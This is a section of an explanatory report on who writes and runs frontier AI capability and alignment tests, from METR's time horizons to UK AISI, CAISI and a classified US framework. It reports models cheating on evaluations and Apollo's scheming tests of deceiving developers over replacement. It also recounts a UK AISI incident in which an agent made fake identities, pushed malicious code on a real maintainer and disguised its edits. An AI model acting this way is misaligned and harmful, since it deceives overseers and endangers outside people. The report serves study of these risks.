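Academics led the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two of the main cyber tests that Anthropic and OpenAI now both use. Anthropic reported results on both for Mythos 5.1, along with tests on the Firefox browser and on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for flaws in open-source software. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a summary of OpenAI's figures, lists both too, plus SEC-bench Pro and a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Biology also has shared tests, but both companies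 rely more on private tests and exercises for their hardest decisions there.

Models now score near the maximum on many of the older tests. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, according to *Section 3* of the online notes on its system card. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports that the best CyberGym score had reached 85.6% by June 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports near-perfect results on the longest tasks in the institute's private set, and a version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's cyber ranges at least once.

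Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in May 2026, and in September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it. Astra scored 39% on a newer set of flaws from June to August. The newer flaws may be harder, and Astra may also have learned about the older ones in training. Test writers can replace old tasks using a steady supply of newly repaired flaws, whereas biologists have to write new questions or run new experiments.

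Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, but nobody knows how much higher a model could score, because some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit. Wang and colleagues do not have a working solution for every task, so a model could solve every solvable task and still score well below 100%.

Neither test settles whether a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level, because both start from flaws that people have already found. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes that level as finding previously unknown flaws and developing new ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. Irregular's own test, FrontierCyber, comes closer to testing for this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but could not break into fully hardened ones. Astra was also hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding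 detection, scoring 52% compared with 51%.

Several groups are writing harder ranges. UK AISI is adding active defences, which RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends. The European Innovation Council funded *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), whose code comes from the company Alias Robotics. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, is an open set of ranges whose tests include getting past a machine's defences. Universities will probably keep writing exploit benchmarks, since new flaws keep appearing and a program can grade the results. They may struggle to match the ranges that governments and contractors build unless open ones like Nuwa's give them a network to build on.

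## Who wrote and runs the tests for autonomy and alignment?

Many groups write cyberattack tests, but public discussion of autonomy relies heavily on one measure from one nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR publishes a chart of "time horizons", which ranks AI models by the length of task they can handle. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that industry leaders, safety organisations and policy analysts cite the chart as evidence of rapid progress. Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called it "many people's first introduction" to the idea that AI will matter a great deal, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Several groups make the best-known alignment tests, and none of these tests has a comparable role in public discussion. Some of the main alignment tools come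 from developers that use them on their own models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether each attempt succeeded. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

To find out how long each task takes a person, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals average about five years of relevant experience. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own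 quality checks.

Staff then connect the model to scaffolding, use a small group of practice tasks to adjust the set-up, and run the model six times on each task in a separate test set. They also look for runs in which the model cheated. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write it is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where t is the time the task takes a human and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

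Suppose an invented model attempts ten tasks at each of four lengths, six times each:

| Human time | Successes in 60 runs | Actual success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 55 | 92% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 41 | 68% | 69% |
| 4 hours | 19 | 32% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 5 | 8% | 8% |

In the best fit, h is two hours and k is about 1.15, so the model's time horizon is two hours, even though none of the tasks takes that long. The same curve gives an 80% time horizon of about 36 minutes.

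The time horizon measures how hard a task a model can do, though people often take it to mean how long the model can work unsupervised. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model will also fail some tasks shorter than its horizon and complete some longer ones, so Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* isn't quite right when it describes the figure as the longest task a model can complete. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

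METR also times people who are new to the task, as a freelancer or a new employee would be. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do an experienced employee's full day of work.

### The November 2026 figures

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), covered 12 models from 2019 to 2025 and found a doubling time of about seven months. Horizons would grow tenfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with a little more than threefold at the older one.

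METR needed longer tasks to measure this. Its previous set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR considered any result above 16 hours unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The horizon of any single model is very uncertain. In a January post, METR (2026) gave the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. The estimate also depends on the type of curve fitted to the results. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. In March, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

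METR publishes its data and analysis code but kept about 85% of the previous task set private, so outsiders can check its statistics more easily than its tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Accounting for failed human attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because counting only the people who finished a task makes it look easier than it is. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

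A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects the interpretation of the older part of the chart, because the leading models' horizons are now well past 30 minutes.

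The bigger question is how far the results apply to work that a program can't check. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure is therefore good evidence about well-specified technical work, but weak evidence that a model could choose a research direction.

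### METR's reports on individual models

METR has also published at least 18 evaluation reports on particular models or groups of models, 15 of them in partnership with the developer. METR marks the partnerships in its list of reports. The list omits the three reports on Anthropic's Mythos models, but the table counts them as partnerships because Anthropic gave METR access to the models before release.

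| Report | Models | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 and Claude | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | Anthropic |
| January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) and o1 | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | None |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | None |
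| April 2025 | Claude 3.7 | Anthropic |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI |
| June 2025 | DeepSeek and Qwen models | None |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |

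The three reports without a partner all cover Chinese open-weight models, which METR could test without asking the developers. None of the 18 reports covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI. However, METR has measured time horizons for some Gemini and Grok models, and it names Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among its past partners in trial risk assessments.

METR's usual tests began to give less useful results in 2026. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on the model's ability, but the tasks weren't hard enough. In its June 2026 report, METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices on a more open-ended task.

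When METR began a normal time-horizon measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model tried to cheat so often that the result depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. According to METR's 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had found in any public model with that set-up. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report.

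METR has since relied more on what developers tell it. Its main evidence on Mythos 5.1 was information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR's 2026 report on Mythos 5.1 also includes results from a few of METR's own tests, for which it had ten business days of access. METR had the same amount of time with Opus 5.5 and used five tasks, according to its 2026 report on that model. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR's 2026 report on Mythos 5.2 relied mainly on that task and information from Anthropic when it called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

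These later reports are best read as an outsider's judgement of evidence that came partly from the developer. METR drafted the summaries for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could then edit them, and METR approved the final text. METR takes no payment for this work, though developers give it free use of their models. It also reviews companies' risk reports and has begun investigating AI research inside companies, most extensively in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

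### Other tests of autonomy

Companies, a government institute and universities have written autonomy tests too, but none has had as much public attention as the time horizon.

| Test | Maker | What the model has to do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (2024) | METR | Solve seven open-ended machine-learning research problems | Compare AI with human experts given the same time |
| MLE-bench (2024) | OpenAI | Enter 75 past contests from Kaggle, a data-science competition site | Measure machine-learning engineering |
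| PaperBench (2025) | OpenAI | Reproduce 20 AI research papers from scratch | Measure the ability to replicate AI research |
| RepliBench (2025) | UK AISI | Do tasks such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's files | Give warning that a model could copy itself and spread |
| CRUX (2026) | Researchers led from Princeton | Complete one long task in the real world | Find abilities that ordinary benchmarks miss |

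RE-Bench is also one of the three task sets used to measure the original time horizon. In METR's 2024 results, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored about twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Models have improved a lot since then, so the result is mostly useful as an early illustration of why METR measures ability by task length.

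OpenAI wrote MLE-bench and PaperBench and ran them for its 2025 system cards as evidence about self-improvement, one of the risks its safety framework tracks. The results informed its own safety decisions. OpenAI released both tests, so other groups can use them. Outside researchers share some of the credit for PaperBench, because the researchers who wrote the 20 papers it uses helped write its rubrics.

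RepliBench tests the skills needed for self-replication separately, which is much safer than letting a model try to replicate itself. As with capture-the-flag puzzles, a high score doesn't show that the model could combine the skills.

CRUX is the main university-led project here, though its authors also include three people from UK AISI and others from companies and nonprofits. Its researchers argue that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for a developer to train on. Benchmarks can also underestimate models, for example when a website's check for human users blocks an agent. CRUX therefore uses very few tasks, lets people help with incidental obstacles, and relies on close reading of what the agent did.

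The first test required Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because of the agent's limitations, when it lost track of some login details. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app accounted for only $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went to checking whether Apple had replied. A single run shows that an agent can do this, but not how often it would succeed or whether another model would do better.

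Kapoor and colleagues also found that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. A pass-or-fail score would not have recorded this behavior, which is better evidence about the model's alignment than about its ability. The researchers had told the agent that they were testing it. That matters much less in a test of ability than in an alignment test, because a model that completes a task has shown that it can do it.

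### Who makes the alignment tests

Apollo Research is the best-known outside author of alignment tests. It specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal while hiding this from the people in charge of it. In a widely cited set of tests from December 2024, Apollo gave models a goal and let them discover a reason to deceive their developers, such as a plan to replace the models. Apollo usually runs its own tests, often on unreleased models, and developers summarise the results in their system cards. In 2025 it worked with OpenAI on training models not to break rules covertly. This research is worthwhile, but Apollo may later have to judge the success of some methods it helped develop.

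Anthropic makes some of the most widely used tools. In Petri, an open-source tool released in October 2025, one AI model plays users and software in a staged conversation with the model under test, and another scores the transcript. Bloom, also open-source, followed in December and generates many scenarios to test for one chosen behaviour.

When Anthropic launched Petri, it published results for 14 models from several companies. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 were roughly tied as the best behaved. That ranking may well have been accurate, but Anthropic had written the scenarios and the scoring and had trained one of the two top models.

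The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI wrote MASK, a 2025 test that separates lying from ignorance. It treats a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, and counts a lie only when the model contradicts that belief under pressure. xAI adopted MASK in its risk framework and ran it on Grok 4. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and co-wrote MASK, has advised xAI.

UK AISI, which built its research-sabotage simulation on Petri, is the most prominent government author. Alignment tests come from more major authors than the autonomy tests behind public debate, which depend on METR's choice of tasks and limited staff time. In mid-2026, for example, METR had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. A developer that writes an alignment test can also train its models on similar situations, perhaps unintentionally, which would make a good score weaker evidence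 of how the model behaves elsewhere. Outsiders can check the developer's result by rerunning an open tool, but they will probably get the same good score if the model has learned to do well in that kind of scenario.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but gave more wrong answers.

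Each company therefore tested the other's models using tests that the models' developer had not written. As a competitor, it had no reason to flatter those models and an incentive to make them look bad, though both companies also published findings that favoured the other. Neither appears to have published a second round. With tools such as Petri, either company can test the other's released models without an agreement, but it would still need an agreement to test unreleased models or versions with relaxed safeguards.

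## What do the UK and US government institutes test, and what do they publish?

UK AISI and CAISI have both tested American companies' closed models with safeguards switched off, which few other outsiders can do. They publish only part of what they find. UK AISI has issued reports on a handful of named closed models, mostly about cyberattacks or alignment, and has combined much of its other work into trend lines. CAISI has published six model reports since it took that name in June 2025, all on Chinese models.

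### Two institutes, five names

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce that had started that year with £100 million. According to AISI (2024), the responsible government department had one AI researcher in June 2023, and within a year the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* included both safety and security in the institute's scope. The government's early evaluation plans, in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, covered AI's effects on society and models that might copy themselves online.

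In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director describes the new remit as clearer and more focused (Beaumont, 2025). The change seems smaller than the new name suggests, because the institute still publishes work on persuasion, emotional reliance and misaligned behaviour.

Companies work with AISI voluntarily. The UK government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute. AISI also announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

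The US AI Safety Institute also dates from November 2023. The Biden administration placed it inside NIST, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, a small fraction of the British sum. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) describes it as a testing ground that both parties considered important, and reports that it narrowly avoided major cuts in early 2025.

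The name in that headline never took effect. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The center became the industry's main federal contact for testing, and its tasks include voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, according to SSTI.

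CAISI became CAISSI, the US centre's third name, after an order from President Trump in September 2026. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that agencies had to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The centre's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems. The mandate doesn't mention testing American models for covert behaviour, which is a large part of UK AISI's alignment work.

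### The published evaluations

The table lists the two institutes' main public reports on particular models, along with British reports that cover several models at once. "Around release" means the report came out close to the model's launch, regardless of when testing began.

| Published | Institute | Models | Risk area | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | UK | Several, unnamed | Biology, chemistry, cyber, autonomy, safeguards | After release |
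| November 2024 | UK and US | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Biology, cyber, software, safeguards | Before release |
| December 2024 | UK and US | o1 | Biology, cyber, software | Before release |
| September 2025 | US | Several DeepSeek models | General ability, security, censorship | After release |
| November 2025 | UK | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Alignment | Opus 4.5 before release |
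| December 2025 | US | Kimi K2 Thinking | General ability, censorship | After release |
| December 2025 | UK | More than 30, in the Trends Report | All areas | Before and after |
| Early 2026 | UK | Seven language models | Cyber | After release |
| April 2026 | UK | Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber | Around release |
| Spring 2026 | UK | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | Around release |
| May 2026 | US | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mostly general ability | After release |
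| July 2026 | UK | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, against closed models | Cyber | After release |
| July 2026 | US | GLM-5.2 | General ability, security, safeguards | After release |
| July 2026 | UK and US | Kimi K3 | Cyber | After release |
| September 2026 | US | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | After release |
| September 2026 | UK | GPT-6 Astra | Alignment | Around release |
| October 2026 | UK | Claude Mythos 5 | Alignment | After release |

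The two joint reports of 2024 are still the broadest that either institute has published on a named closed model. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet far outperformed other models in biological research, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. It matched and sometimes beat human experts when it could use software for analysing DNA and protein sequences. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* reports that publicly available jailbreaks defeated its safeguards in most cases. Readers could therefore compare the developer's own account of the model's abilities and safeguards with an outside assessment.

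Neither institute has since published a separate biology report on a named closed model. UK AISI's two biology posts of October 2026 covered related questions, such as whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological software from a published paper. Its reports on individual closed models since 2024 all concern cyberattacks or alignment, and all those models come from Anthropic or OpenAI. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Cohere have not yet led to a comparable public report on any of their models.

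Security concerns probably explain some of the lack of published biology results, because a detailed report could show attackers which model to use and for what. They explain less of the difference in what the institutes publish about each company's models. UK AISI could publish a cyber report on a Gemini model in the same form as its report on GPT-5.5 without revealing anything more dangerous.

UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step cyberattacks. It then reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks. Both reports gave the public an outside result near launch, when it was most useful. The institute also tested Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, which the public knows mainly because something went wrong. It hasn't published a similar report on either model's cyber ability.

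Anthropic and OpenAI have both published some of UK AISI's findings in their own system cards.

### The Trends Report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the report is meant to inform policy and public debate, and the institute also shares findings from its evaluations with companies and national-security officials.

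In biology, the institute compares models with people who have PhDs or similar experience. On its private set of open-ended biology questions, experts averaged 38%, and the best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%. On questions about fixing failed biology experiments, experts scored 44%, and the leading models scored almost 90% higher in relative terms, or a little over 80%.

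Models could also write workable laboratory protocols by late 2024. UK AISI scored each protocol from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 meant an essential component was missing, and checked selected protocols in a real laboratory. The study in which novices wrote virus-recovery protocols came from the same programme. According to the report, novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in internal studies, and those who used it more did better. The report gives no success rates for these studies, and heavier users may have done better because they were more diligent. The eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is much better evidence on whether models help novices with laboratory work, even though its result was inconclusive.

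UK AISI grades its cyberattack tasks by the experience a human would need to complete them. The best models completed under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and about half two years later. In 2025 the institute first saw a model complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience. It also estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, or faster. For this it used METR's method with experts' estimates of how long each task takes. By May 2026 AISI was reporting a doubling every few months.

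The cyber work also includes a rare measurement of how much elicitation affects a model's results. Staff spent two weeks improving one model's tools and instructions on a set of practice tasks, and its success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points, so an evaluation without that work would have understated the model's ability. The best set-up reached 25% success with about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved one needed.

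In tests of autonomy, models completed fewer than 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025. Success on 11 of the 20 RepliBench tasks, which test the skills a model would need to copy itself, rose from under 5% to over 60%. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to set up a copy and keep it running. UK AISI found no model that tried to replicate itself or deliberately underperformed on a test without being prompted to.

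The safeguard results are the most useful part of the report for judging developers. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. For biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to break one model with a known technique. A model released six months later took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new technique. The report names neither system, so readers can't tell which developer improved its defences so much. More capable models were hardly better defended, as capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack in a public competition.

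AISI is open about this choice and says the report describes general trends and doesn't try to compare models or developers. Many of its charts show the best result so far, so they wouldn't show if a newer model did worse than its predecessor. The report is good evidence that abilities rose quickly, but a reader can't use it to check a particular system card.

Companies may also give the institute access partly because it keeps them anonymous. A company that expected a public ranking of its safeguards might be less willing to share an unreleased model, and the institute has no legal power to require companies to do so. But the named reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggest that companies will accept some publicity, at least about their models' capabilities.

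Raconteur contrasts the two detailed reports the institute had published by then with 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 anonymised models. The contrast is somewhat unfair, because most of those attempts probably came from a red-teaming project with the company Gray Swan rather than from unpublished evaluations. The 62,000 harmful behaviours mentioned in the same passage match Beaumont's figure for that project.

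### The incident in UK AISI's own tests

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. An AI agent in a cyber evaluation had been targeting people outside the test. AISI published its *Incident Report* (2026) about a week later.

The evaluation compared an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are a weak basis for comparing the models, because most of the actions belonged to one line of activity and later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

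In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files to real people to try to get them or their coding tools to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

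UK AISI had given the agents internet access, so they hadn't broken out of their isolated environment. This access was standard in its cyber tests and let agents download tools as an attacker would. UK AISI had also turned off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution, which may well have encouraged the misbehaviour. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

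AISI had earlier warning signs. In April, an agent in one of its isolated environments had identified the organisation running it and one of the operators. A week before the alert, AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The institute concedes it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

UK AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the alert came late. The activity had begun on 25 July, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026). Nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran, and the agent's use of Tor set off the general security monitoring. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against relying on detection after the fact.

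AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months, during which OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating for cybersecurity. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume. By then staff had tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring of tests, and reassessed how they design evaluations.

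In August, UK AISI also said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. Meanwhile, it published research prompted by the incident. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted a real supply-chain attack. The incident gave unusually clear evidence of deceptive behaviour outside a staged scenario, though it remains uncertain how far Mythos 5 had registered that the people were real.

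The institute deserves credit for quickly publishing the number of runs, the models' names and its own mistakes. It gives less detail about many tests that go as planned.

### CAISI and the Chinese models

NIST's updates largely support the impression that CAISI publishes reports on Chinese models but not on American ones. Of the eight model reports in the table that involve the US institute, six concern Chinese models. The other two are the joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which date from the Biden administration. Since the renaming, NIST has listed plenty of other work, including guidance on statistics and monitoring, but no report on an American model.

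Policy explains much of this pattern. According to NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to "publish evaluations of frontier models from the PRC". CAISI must also assess American systems, but its mandate doesn't call for publishing the results. Access is also a factor, since CAISI can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission.

Some results for closed American models are public because reports on Chinese models include them for comparison. NIST's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro gives their scores in software engineering, science and mathematics. NIST also warns that CAISI's scores on one coding test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and token budgets. For the joint report on Kimi K3, NIST explains that the institutes disabled the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. They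 almost certainly needed the developers' help to do this. CAISI therefore holds results on American models without these safeguards, and since 2025 it has published them only for comparison with Chinese models.

Much of what CAISI publishes covers subjects other than severe harm. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking includes a "CCP alignment score", the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers support (NIST, 2025). The full assessment of GLM-5.2 covers the developer's stock-market flotation and revenue, and NIST lists the developer's self-reported scores as a source alongside CAISI's own tests. Such reports are useful to a government that wants to know how far behind its competitor is, but they are only partly safety evaluations.

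CAISI has published some findings in favour of Chinese models, although its job of promoting American technology gives it a reason to make them look weak. NIST (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI also took GLM-5.3's cyber abilities seriously enough that Anthropic's own warning, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), cites its assessment.

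The centre also shapes tests that others will run. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is draft guidance on uplift studies, open for public comment until February 2027. A month before the draft was released, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of chemistry risks and the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Chemistry has had far fewer tests than biology, so this work may be more valuable than another comparison with DeepSeek.

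### The classified testing framework

Since the summer of 2026, American government testing has also had a classified track. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, national-security agencies build a way to measure advanced cyber capability and identify "covered frontier models" that pass a secret threshold. The government asks participating companies for up to 30 days' access to such a model before they give it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes these terms.

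The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, has the authority to set the standard and decide which models meet it. CAISI has a mandate for unclassified evaluations, but also coordinates with defence and intelligence agencies on methods. In August a White House official said that the framework was complete and that talks on next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

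As of September, the administration had still not published its framework for testing AI models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government sent it 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement in September. Around the end of October, however, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

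There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret. Developers could train on published tasks, and the tasks might reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about. A published threshold could also tempt a company to aim for a score just below it. These reasons don't justify hiding the rest of the framework, such as which agency runs a test, how a company can contest a finding or who qualifies as a trusted partner.

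Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, that rules known only to a few powerful people invite corruption and avoidable mistakes. Marcus goes further and calls the framework secret regulation of which models companies may release. Companies can decline to join, which seems inconsistent with his description, although a firm that wants government contracts may not feel free to refuse.

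The Federation of American Scientists makes the narrower and stronger criticism that nobody outside can catch an error when one official both sets the standard and applies it. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The research centres would be an improvement, but they wouldn't be fully independent, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds many of them.

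### Other governments

Other countries' institutes have mostly worked on shared methods. They belong to what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2025, the network published its joint tests of AI agents, which covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. It met in Seoul a year later to discuss evaluation practice. AISI has also signed separate agreements or statements with Canada, France, Australia and Germany.

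Japan's AI Safety Institute has gone further and published its own model evaluation. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* that the institute released an assessment of how well GLM-5.3 writes attack code on 30 October 2026. Like CAISI, it chose a Chinese open-weight model.

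## Are open-weight models tested by outsiders more than closed ones?

Outsiders can test open-weight models more freely than closed ones, but they rarely test them as thoroughly. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, evaluators can test the model without permission or a contract, and nobody can withdraw their access if the results are embarrassing.

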